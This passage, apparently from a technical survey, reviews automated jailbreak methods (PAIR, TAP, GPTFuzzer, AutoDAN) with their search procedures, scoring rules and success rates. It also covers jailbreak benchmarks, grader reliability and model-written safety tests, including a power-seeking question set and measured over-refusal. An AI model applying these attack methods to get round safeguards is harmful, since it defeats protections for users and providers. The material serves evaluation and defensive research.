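Much of PAIR's success seems to come from starting many separate streams rather than from the refinement its name emphasises. Most successes came on the first or second query of a stream, and further rounds added less and less. In streams of more than 50 rounds, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The choice of attacker also mattered. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded 88% of the time and the much larger GPT-3.5 only 69%. Chao and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it a worse attacker, and that open models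 were easier to keep to the required output format.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a wider search and a way to discard poor attempts. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes four variations of each prompt. An evaluator model removes variations that have drifted from the original request before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts with their histories and repeats the process, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and no pruning.

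With GPT-4 as the target, TAP succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR succeeded on 60% of the same requests with an average of 39.6. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used about twice as many queries. On Llama 2-7B, TAP succeeded on 4% and PAIR on none.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed one component at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded 84% of the time, with 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, the success rate fell to 48%, even though the team repeated the search up to 40 times to make up for fewer attempts. When they stopped removing off-topic prompts, the rate fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries, because off-topic prompts can score well enough to push more relevant ones out of the ten places.

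Query counts include only the messages sent to the target, but TAP also has to run the attacker and evaluator models. Pruning reduces the number of target queries partly by running the evaluator more often. This makes sense if the target is slow, expensive or likely to block a persistent user, but total computation may not fall as much.

### Mutating prompts that people wrote: GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN

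By 2023 people had shared many handwritten jailbreaks online. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used them as starting points in *GPTFUZZER*, which applies software fuzzing to chatbots. They collected 77 templates, each with a gap for the harmful question, and put them in a pool. GPTFuzzer then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a template from the pool.
2. A language model changes it, for example by rephrasing it, shortening it or combining it with another template.
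3. The program inserts a question and sends the result to the target.
4. A classifier judges the answer. If the attack succeeded, the new template joins the pool, and otherwise the program discards it.

GPTFuzzer needs only black-box access to its target. Unlike TensorFuzz, it does not use the target's internal state, so it keeps only templates that succeed and discards those that came close.

Choosing which template to change involves a trade-off between using those that have worked and trying others. One standard rule that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template the score

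r̄ + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r̄ is the template's average reward, N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the program has picked it, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose that after 100 rounds the program has picked one template 50 times, with an average reward of 0.3, and another only once, with a reward of 0. With c = 0.5 their scores are about 0.51 and 1.07, so the program tries the neglected one again. With c = 0.1 they are 0.34 and 0.21, and it returns to the proven one.

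Yu and colleagues found that this rule tended to concentrate on the descendants of a few templates. They replaced it with a tree search that sometimes goes back to an ancestor and gives less credit to long lines of descent. On Llama 2-7B, the best single template from the tree search worked for 60 of 100 questions, compared with 55 for the standard rule and 37 for random selection. The gap between the first two is small for a test of this size.

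GPTFuzzer owed much of its success to the handwritten templates it started from. The best of these succeeded on 99% of the questions with both ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, which left the fuzzer little to improve. On Llama 2-7B, the best handwritten template succeeded on only 20%, and none of the 77 worked on 46 of the 100 questions. With a limit of 500 queries per question, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates and on 21 when it started from templates that had never worked on that model.

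The average number of queries was about 22 with the five best templates and 359 with the failed ones. The lower figure excludes the 7,700 queries used to find the best five in an earlier trial, which tested 77 templates on 100 questions.

Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the new templates often resemble the old ones, so the method rarely finds a new kind of attack. It also leaves the harmful question unchanged, so a keyword filter could catch it. The method sends so many queries that a provider may block the account.

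AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), also starts from a handwritten jailbreak but uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. A language model rewords the original into a set of versions. In each round, the program scores them, keeps the best unchanged, and creates new ones by swapping sentences between prompts and having a model reword them. It also scores words by the average success of the prompts that contain them, and replaces words in other prompts with high-scoring near-synonyms.

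AutoDAN scores prompts as GCG does, by the probability that the target's reply opens with agreement. It therefore needs the target's internal probabilities, but not its gradients, and its developers ran the search on open models. Because the score is graded, AutoDAN can keep a prompt that is improving but has not yet succeeded, which GPTFuzzer cannot do.

AutoDAN's prompts are ordinary sentences, and a perplexity filter did not reduce its success rate on any of the three models tested. On Llama 2-7B it succeeded for 66% of requests, compared with 43% for GCG, when a language model scored the answers. Its prompts also transferred better, with those developed on Llama 2 succeeding on GPT-3.5 for 73% of requests, compared with 15% for GCG's strings.

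The team got these results after removing Llama 2's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. AutoDAN performed poorly when Llama 2 had a strong system prompt. It was also only slightly faster than GCG, taking about 12 minutes per prompt instead of 15.

### How the methods compare

The table gives the settings and limits that each method's developers reported, except that GCG's weakness to filters comes from later tests.

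| Method | Access | What it scores | What it keeps between rounds | Typical effort per request | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | White-box, with gradients | Probability of an agreeing opening | The current string | About 256,000 evaluations | Heavy computing; gibberish that filters can catch |
| PAIR | Black-box | Success or failure of each answer | The history of each stream | At most 90 queries | Weak on Llama 2 and early Claude models |
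| TAP | Black-box | Relevance of each prompt, then each answer from 1 to 10 | The ten best prompts and their histories | 12 to 116 queries on average, depending on the target | Extra evaluator calls; weak on Llama 2 |
| GPTFuzzer | Black-box | Success or failure of each answer | A pool of successful templates | 22 to 359 queries on average, depending on the seeds | Needs handwritten templates; finds few new kinds of attack |
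| AutoDAN | White-box, without gradients | Probability of an agreeing opening | A population of prompts | About 12 minutes on one graphics processor | Needs a handwritten prompt; weak against strong system prompts |

The published success rates cannot be used to rank the attacks. Chao and colleagues found a 2% success rate for GCG on Llama 2-7B in their main experiments, but Mehrotra and colleagues cite 54% for the same attack and model, with a different set of requests and GPT-4 as the grader.

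The choice of grader alone can create a large gap in measured success rates. Chao and colleagues compared six graders with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 answers. Llama Guard, the open classifier they later used, missed 47% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers. GPT-4 missed 7% and wrongly flagged 16%. At those error rates, if 60% of a set of answers were truly harmful, the measured rate would be about 35% with Llama Guard and 62% with GPT-4.

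*Fair ASR* (2026) notes that papers also differ in their query limits and extra model calls. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, was an early attempt to compare the methods under common rules.

### What remained in use by 2026

PAIR and TAP remain relevant. *Fair ASR* lists both among current methods that use an attacker model, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives TAP as its example of such a method. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on PAIR, calls PAIR a "general red teaming template" for other attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) still uses PAIR and AutoDAN in its experiments, with GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker model.

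GCG is still used, but in a narrower role. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* assumes an attacker without access to the target's internals, so the only GCG prompts it includes are ones developed on another model. Newer systems also continue to use fuzzing and reuse earlier attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks in the era of agents, describes PAPILLON, which mutates short prompts, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores attack strategies and retrieves them in later attempts. Despite its name, AutoDAN-Turbo is closer to PAIR than to the original AutoDAN, because an attacker model writes its prompts.

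The usual argument for attacker models is that they don't need access to the target model's internals. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) points out that white-box methods, which do need that access, are often impossible to use on commercial models, and that black-box attacks are a more realistic threat. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, includes only black-box attacks.

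That argument applies to outsiders and to tests that imitate them. A company testing its own model has the weights, and Perez and colleagues counted access to gradients among the advantages of an internal red team. Its better reasons to use an attacker model are practical. An attacker model can test a complete product, including filters that provide no gradients, with a small fraction of the computation GCG needs. It also writes prompts that people can read, so they can more easily understand a failure and judge whether a real user might cause it.

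The 2023 methods are all limited to attacks that must succeed in a single message, even when the attacker model has a long history of earlier attempts. According to *AJAR* (2026), recent attacks are increasingly planned over several turns of a conversation, so the testing software has to keep track of branching dialogues and return to an earlier point when a branch fails.

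## Shared benchmarks and automatic graders, from 2024

The attack papers of 2022 and 2023 nearly all reported a success rate, but they measured it in different ways. In 2024 several groups published shared benchmarks so that researchers could test attacks and defences under the same rules. Later studies checked the automatic graders more closely and found errors sometimes large enough to change which attack looks strongest.

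### Why early results could not be compared

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found nine different evaluation set-ups in ten earlier papers. GCG's developers used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests written by a language model, and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. TAP's developers used 50 of those requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. GPTFuzzer's developers used 100 other questions and a classifier they had trained themselves.

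Testers cut off each reply after a set number of tokens, but nobody had standardised that number. With keyword graders, changing it alone moved the success rate by up to 30%, because these graders search for refusal phrases and a longer reply is more likely to contain one.

Some of the test questions were also poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench. Another set included a question about whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without listing any symptoms. A third included a question that GPT-4 readily answers without a jailbreak, so any attack would get credit for it.

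### HarmBench

HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, which are descriptions of something harmful that an attack tries to make the target do. They come in four formats:

- 200 standard behaviours, each a self-contained request
- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of a protected book or song
- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a supporting text, such as a profile of a person
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which come with an image.

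The behaviours cover cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. Mazeika's team had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary to guide them in writing behaviours by hand. They removed or changed requests that many people might make for good reasons. They also wanted to include many requests that a search engine could not satisfy. In a small check with Google, one team member found answers to half of 20 requests sampled from AdvBench, but to none of 20 contextual behaviours from HarmBench.

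The benchmark is designed to be broad, since most earlier test sets had fewer than 100 distinct behaviours. It is also designed to make results comparable, so every target model generates 512 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and the same grader scores every reply.

The third aim, robust metrics, concerns attacks that use a grader's verdicts to choose their prompts. If the same grader also computes the final score, its mistakes can inflate the result. HarmBench therefore forbids attackers from optimising against its official grader and supplies a second one, built on a different model, for use during the search. The separation is only partial, because the second grader made 26 of the official grader's 41 errors on a set of human-labelled answers. HarmBench also reserves 410 of the behaviours for final testing and leaves 100 for development.

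Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, including one they had trained as a defence. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. In six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, size made no difference to robustness within a family, whereas Anthropic's 2022 study had found that larger models trained with RLHF were harder to attack. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

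The defence, called R2D2, applied adversarial training to a language model. During fine-tuning, the team kept a pool of 180 GCG attacks, continually updated them against the changing model, and trained the model to refuse them. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2-7B. The improvement was smaller against PAIR and TAP, which work differently from GCG, so training against one attack may not protect equally well against others.

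### JailbreakBench

HarmBench standardises the attacks as well as the questions. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) instead let attackers adapt to each defence and asked them to submit the prompts they found. The benchmark stores these prompts with the target model's replies and the grader's verdicts, so that others can check a claimed result. It has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic to identify models that refuse too much. Llama 2-7B refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

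In JailbreakBench's first results for Llama 2-7B, PAIR succeeded on none of the harmful behaviours and GCG on 3%, but a random search that started from an optimised handwritten template succeeded on 90%. The low rates for PAIR and GCG were therefore poor evidence that the model was secure. HarmBench reported a 31.8% success rate for GCG on the same model. The JailbreakBench team attributed its lower figures for GCG mainly to harder behaviours and a stricter grader.

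### How graders reach a verdict

Keyword matching is the simplest method. A program searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This is fast, free and repeatable, but a reply can avoid those phrases without answering the request. A keyword grader correctly rejected only 28% of the random harmless paragraphs that Mazeika's team gave it. Keyword matching also fails when a target refuses at first and then complies.

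HarmBench's grader is a classifier that learned from labelled examples, a version of Llama 2-13B that the team trained to imitate GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies, found those on which the classifier and GPT-4 disagreed, and added them to the training data. Other classifiers, such as the first Llama Guard, were built for content moderation. That task differs from judging whether an attack succeeded, because a reply can contain offensive language without helping the attacker, or give dangerous instructions politely.

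A prompted language model is a general model given written grading instructions. It needs no special training, but it may refuse to grade harmful text, as Llama 3-8B often did in JailbreakBench's trials. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may change it without notice, so JailbreakBench uses an open model, Llama 3-70B.

The benchmarks' developers checked several graders against human labels:

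| Grader | Agreement with people, HarmBench labels | Agreement with people, JailbreakBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Llama Guard (trained classifier) | 66.9% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 93.2% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's grading prompt | 88.4% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3-70B with a custom prompt | not tested | 90.7% |

HarmBench's classifier did much worse on the second set. GPT-4 had supplied its training labels, and the developers had used the first set to tune GPT-4's instructions, so the 93.2% score on that set was probably optimistic. A third of the second set consisted of harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flagged many of them.

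A rubric splits the verdict into narrower questions and combines the answers by a fixed rule. The grader is usually still a prompted language model, but it has to answer each question separately.

### StrongREJECT: scoring how useful an answer is

Souly and colleagues developed their rubric after trying to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The attack's developers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4. Souly's team found that GPT-4 had not refused the requests, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent and would not have helped an attacker.

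Their rubric, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the target refused, and how specific and convincing the answer is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and a program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for how convincing it is has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5. Fluent nonsense with the lowest rating on both also scores 0.

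The team suspected that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. To separate a model's ability from its willingness to answer, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. A grader that checks only for refusal misses this loss of quality and therefore overrates such jailbreaks.

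To validate the rubric, five people rated each of 1,361 answers, and the team used the median rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On average, keyword matching scored the answers 0.48 above the human ratings, GPT-4 with PAIR's prompt scored them 0.15 above, and StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier each scored them about 0.01 above. Keyword matching also tended to reverse the human ranking of the jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

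HarmBench and StrongREJECT define a successful attack differently. To measure safety training separately from ability, HarmBench counts any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the model writes code with errors. StrongREJECT gives little credit for an answer that would not help an attacker. HarmBench's definition suits a developer who wants to know whether a model refuses when it should, since a more capable successor with the same weakness could do real harm. StrongREJECT's definition is better for estimating what an attacker could gain today.

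*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a related rubric used at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers. Graders first rate the request without seeing the reply, because a harmless reply can make the request look innocent. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target.

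A newer grader, JADES, splits each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared it with five others on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same language model for all the graders that needed one. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. JailbreakBench's prompt, which produces a single verdict, was among the least accurate. JADES's developers created the first set, so it might have favoured their grader, but JADES also did best on the second.

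### Why high agreement is not enough

Even a grader with high agreement can badly distort a success rate when successes are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tests truly succeed. A grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

- It correctly flags 0.90 × 50 = 45 successes.
- It wrongly flags 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 failures.
- It therefore reports 92.5 successes, a rate of 9.25% instead of 5%.

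The grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 45 / 92.5, or about 49%. Its recall, the share of true successes that it catches, is 90%. It labels 94.75% of the tests correctly, slightly less than the 95% that a grader would get right by never flagging anything.

The same grader does much better when successes are common. If 500 of the 1,000 tests succeed, it flags 450 of them correctly and another 25 falsely. It therefore reports a success rate of 47.5%, and about 95% of its flags are correct. A grader validated on a balanced set of answers can therefore be unreliable for a well-defended model. In one of Mu's sets, 73 of 330 answers were successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's prompt matched human labels on 85.5% of all 330 answers, but more than a third of its flags were false.

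If a tester knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

For the example, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same in the new test as in the validation set. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the rates often differ.

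### Errors when the target, attack or style changes

Changes in writing style can mislead a grader even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that style changes raised the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 0.24. Deliberate changes to the answers made some graders judge every harmful answer safe. In more general tests of language models as graders, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting reduced reliability more than changes in meaning. This matters when comparing targets, because each model formats its answers differently.

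The largest human check of automatic graders is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept only replies that StrongREJECT's small trained version had flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other graders, tested on a balanced subset, performed only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, for example, correctly graded 45% of one model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of another's.

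The sample included only replies that one grader had already flagged, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The results therefore do not mean that graders guess at random on all replies. But the flagged replies are the ones counted in a published success rate, so the finding is still serious.

False flags are especially likely to inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 50 harmless replies is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision.

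Graders can also miss most successful attacks. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same 900 replies and the same instructions, which offered four labels: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The share labelled compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, gave the lowest figures because they labelled most compliant replies as evasion. Many of the attacks had presented the request as part of a story or a historical account, and the instructions listed fiction as a sign of evasion.

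On replies from a second target, one of the small graders never used the compliance label, but it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of the replies because most were clear refusals. Without the three small graders, the highest compliance rate any grader gave was at most 2.8 times the lowest on each of four sets of replies. This gap is much smaller than with all the graders included, but still large enough to change the ranking of similar attacks.

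The choice between two capable graders also affects the measured success rate. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent safety graders gave rates about 30% apart for two of its targets.

The wording of the grader's instructions has a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the same grading instructions and used them with a single grader on six models' replies to HarmBench's text requests. For one model, the share of replies labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. The models with the highest and lowest rates stayed the same, but some in the middle changed places. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which version was most accurate.

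Rewriting a grader's instructions may not be enough to make it apply a different policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that 13 graders, tested in five languages, mostly kept to their built-in definition of safety when given a new one. A bank or a school that adds its own rules to a grader's prompt should check that the verdicts change.

### Remedies

Testers can sometimes replace the grader's judgement with a program that checks for a definite result. HarmBench does this for copyright using a method called MinHash, which splits the protected text into overlapping chunks, computes a short numerical fingerprint (a hash) for each, and looks for matching fingerprints in the reply. This also catches near copies. Copyright is a good use for such a check because, in Zhang's experiment, rewording the instructions moved the harmful rate for copyright requests by 39.6 percentage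 points, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. Such checks work better for agents, whose actions leave traces, than for open-ended advice.

Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong. When all the other graders had misjudged a reply, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. The researchers suggest collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being correct, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is correct. The benefit is smaller if the same kind of reply keeps fooling the grader.

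The same team also released ReliableBench, a subset of 41 requests on which graders are more accurate. Average accuracy on it is still only 70%. Choosing requests that are easy to judge could also leave out subtle harms, such as propaganda, that a tester may care about most.

Better reporting takes little extra work. Bin Safi recommends publishing the grader's exact version and instructions, the number of replies given each label, and the non-refusal rate alongside the compliance rate. A count of 180 evasive replies and no compliant ones is a warning sign that readers can spot without human labels. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports its grader's error rates separately for each domain and target, which is more useful than a single average if errors vary between them.

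The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of the replies from the test itself. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 replies, most chosen because the grader had been inconsistent or had abstained. Against these labels, the grader had a precision of 85% and a recall of 69%, so it understated the attacks' success. Using the human labels raised the measured success rate by up to six percentage points per safeguard but did not change the study's main conclusion.

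An audit can also check whether a grader applies the same standard to each group being compared. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of attacks that use images, a person labelled 250 replies from four experimental conditions. The sample included extra borderline cases, which the researchers weighted to estimate the effect on the full results. Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points, without changing the main order of the conditions.

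Human labels are not perfect either. The three experts who labelled JailbreakBench's answers agreed about 95% of the time. In Bin Safi's study, which used finer categories and harder cases, pairs of people agreed on 85% of the replies from one target and 79% of those from another. An audit therefore needs written criteria and at least some replies that two people label independently. Auditors also need to repeat it for new targets and attacks, because the grader's error rates may change.

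## Benchmarks built with the help of models

Mazeika's team wrote HarmBench's 510 behaviours by hand. Teams have to redo this work when a benchmark's questions leak into training data or become too easy, and many now use language models for part of it. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 audit, estimated that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in the SafetyPrompts database contained questions written by models.

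### The construction pipeline

Most published pipelines include some version of these steps. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its chatbot gives out patient data.

1. Choose a risk taxonomy, a structured list of what could go wrong. The hospital might divide "privacy" into medical records, billing and staff details.
2. Write seed cases. Experts write a few examples for each risk to show what a good test looks like.
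3. Generate variants. A model writes many more cases from the seeds, from the definition of the risk or from background documents.
4. Remove invalid and duplicate cases, usually with a mixture of programs and models.
5. Label each case with what counts as a failure. For a harmful request, the correct response is usually a refusal.
6. Select for difficulty. The team runs the cases on a few models and drops those that every model passes.
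7. Audit by hand. People read a sample and estimate how many cases are faulty.
8. Release the benchmark, and refresh it when it goes stale.

Mistakes in the early steps are hard to repair later. If the hospital leaves billing out of its taxonomy, the generator is unlikely to write a test for it, and an auditor who reads a sample of the finished cases will see nothing wrong.

### Model-written evaluations, 2022

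*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in December 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, includes a dataset on advanced AI risk. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as an inclination to seek wealth or power. People wrote about a third of the questions, and a language model wrote the rest one at a time, using a description of the category and some examples. A separate call to a model labelled the answer that would show the behaviour, and crowd workers spot-checked the results.

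The questions are about a chatbot's own inclinations and involve no attacker, so they are not security tests. But people and a model wrote questions on the same subjects, so the 2024 audit could compare the two sets directly. A chatbot should respond alike to both sets if they measure the same thing, but the share of answers showing the behaviour differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

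It isn't obvious which set's results to trust. The auditors found faulty items in both, including missing answer options and wrong answer keys. A language model that graded every question for quality gave the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. Using a more recent model to generate new questions reduced the gap in responses to two or three points, but only after the auditors told it to write about topics extracted from the human-written set. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from differences in subject matter, which reviewers would not notice by checking questions one at a time for errors.

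The auditors also proposed a filter called limit testing. They give a model a definition of power-seeking and ask it for the most and the least power-seeking answer to each question. If the model cannot give both, the question is often confusing, mislabelled or so extreme that the model refuses to answer.

### S-Eval: from a taxonomy to 220,000 cases

In *S-Eval*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated most of the pipeline. They used government policies and companies' content rules to draw up a taxonomy of 102 risks in eight broad groups. Professional content reviewers then wrote or collected the seed prompts.

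Ordinary chatbots generate harmful requests poorly because their safety training interferes. When the team asked GPT-4 for test prompts about crime, it refused 80% of the time, and only 12.3% of the requests produced a usable prompt. Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba, never refused, but only 19% of its prompts were usable. After the team fine-tuned it on their own examples, 82.8% were usable.

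The fine-tuned generator can work from the definition of a risk, from material the team collected online, or from an existing prompt. The last option helps to refresh the benchmark, because the generator can write a less obvious version of a prompt that chatbots have learned to refuse.

A program removes duplicates by comparing each pair of prompts on the same risk:

similarity = 0.2 × (similarity of meaning) + 0.8 × (similarity of wording)

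The filter treats two prompts as duplicates if their combined score exceeds 0.55. Meaning has a weight of 0.2 in that score and wording has a weight of 0.8. Two prompts that score 1.0 on meaning because they mean exactly the same thing, but only 0.4 on wording, have a total of 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52, so both stay. The filter catches near copies but lets many paraphrases through, so the benchmark may contain far fewer distinct ideas than prompts.

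A second filter removes harmless prompts. Several chatbots answer each prompt, and a grader estimates how safe each answer is. If the average estimate is 0.95 or higher, the program drops the prompt. The team can adjust this threshold, or substitute safer chatbots, as models improve. The finished benchmark has 20,000 basic prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and ten jailbreak versions of each.

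### AutoBencher: construction as optimisation

S-Eval starts from a list of risks and tries to fill it. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, start from the properties a good benchmark should have, turn each property into a number, and search for questions that score well. The search runs over topics, such as cryptocurrency scams, rather than single questions. For safety tests the problem is

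maximise ASR(D_c) subject to harm(c) = 1,

where c is the description of a topic, D_c is a set of questions on it, and ASR is the share of those questions that the tested models answer instead of refusing. The condition harm(c) = 1 means that the topic is a harmful one. The search repeats five steps:

1. An evaluator model, GPT-4 in the experiments, proposes ten topics.
2. A person removes any that aren't harmful.
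3. The evaluator writes ten questions on each remaining topic.
4. A candidate model answers them, and the program records how often it refuses.
5. The evaluator receives all the topics so far with their scores, and uses them to propose the next ten.

After ten rounds, the program ranks the topics and writes a larger set of questions on the best ones. A run costs about $15. Without the feedback in step 5, the evaluator tends to suggest well-known topics, which are too easy.

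AutoBencher also builds tests of knowledge and mathematics, where wrong answer keys are a bigger risk. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the evaluator information that the tested models don't get. For history, the evaluator reads a Wikipedia article before writing its questions, and for mathematics it writes a program to compute each answer. This also lets it write questions that it couldn't reliably answer on its own. Human reviewers found errors in about 5% of the questions, which is similar to the upper end of error rates for human-made datasets.

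The safety questions had an average success rate of 38%, compared with 28% for HarmBench's requests and 8% for XSTest. Li and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 20 points, measured against the average of the two older sets. XSTest is a weak comparison because it is designed to catch models that refuse too much. The improvement over HarmBench alone is 10 points, and HarmBench's requests with GCG strings attached had a higher success rate than the safety questions, at 45%.

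The safety objective is flawed because it counts every answer as a failure, so the search will tend to favour questions that models are right to answer. The person in step 2 checks only topics. One published example asks how the hero might disable a pursuer's car in a film scene. However, people who read the generated questions labelled 98.4% of them harmful, so the problem was probably small in this dataset.

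### Jailbreak Distillation: selecting from generated attacks

Attack generators such as TAP write different prompts for each target, which makes targets hard to compare. A fixed set of prompts is fair to every target but quickly becomes outdated. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by running attacks in advance and keeping the best prompts as a fixed test.

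The team took 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and ran four published attack generators, including TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, against four small open models. They used these "development models" to build the benchmark and reported results on other models. A program then selected 500 of the generated prompts. The team also built a multi-turn version. Testers can refresh the benchmark by rerunning the process with newer models and attacks.

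Zhang and colleagues judge a benchmark by four measures:

- Effectiveness is the attack success rate, averaged over the tested models.
- Separability is the share of pairs of models whose success rates differ clearly, meaning that their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Coverage is the share of the 200 goals with at least one prompt in the benchmark.
- Versatility is the share of goals for which at least one prompt succeeds against a given model, averaged over models.

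They tried several rules for choosing prompts from the pool. The results below, in percent, are for ten models that were not used to build the benchmark.

| Rule | Effectiveness | Separability | Versatility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 95 |
| Prompts that fool the most development models | 81.8 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 77.5 |
| Best prompt for each goal in turn | 73.3 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 100 |
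| One prompt per goal, then the most effective | 80.3 | 75.6 | 81.0 | 100 |
| HarmBench's requests, unaltered | 18.4 | 75.6 | 18.4 | 100 |

Selection made a large difference to effectiveness, even though all the prompts came from existing attacks. But the most effective benchmark was worse than random choice at telling models apart. It separated 32 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models, while the random set separated 39. If most prompts fool most models, scores can't differ much. A tester who wants to rank models would do better with the rule that takes each goal in turn.

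The paper reports that every held-out model failed on more than 60% of the prompts, but its check for bias lists a failure rate of 7.0% for Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with an added defence. An attack's success on ordinary models may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on a specially defended one.

A renewable benchmark is useful only if a new edition gives similar results. Zhang and colleagues built a second edition that shared no prompts with the first. The two editions' rankings of ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, which means that four of the 45 pairs changed order. This agreement is enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not to determine which of two models with similar scores is safer.

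### AutoBaxBuilder: testing the code that models write

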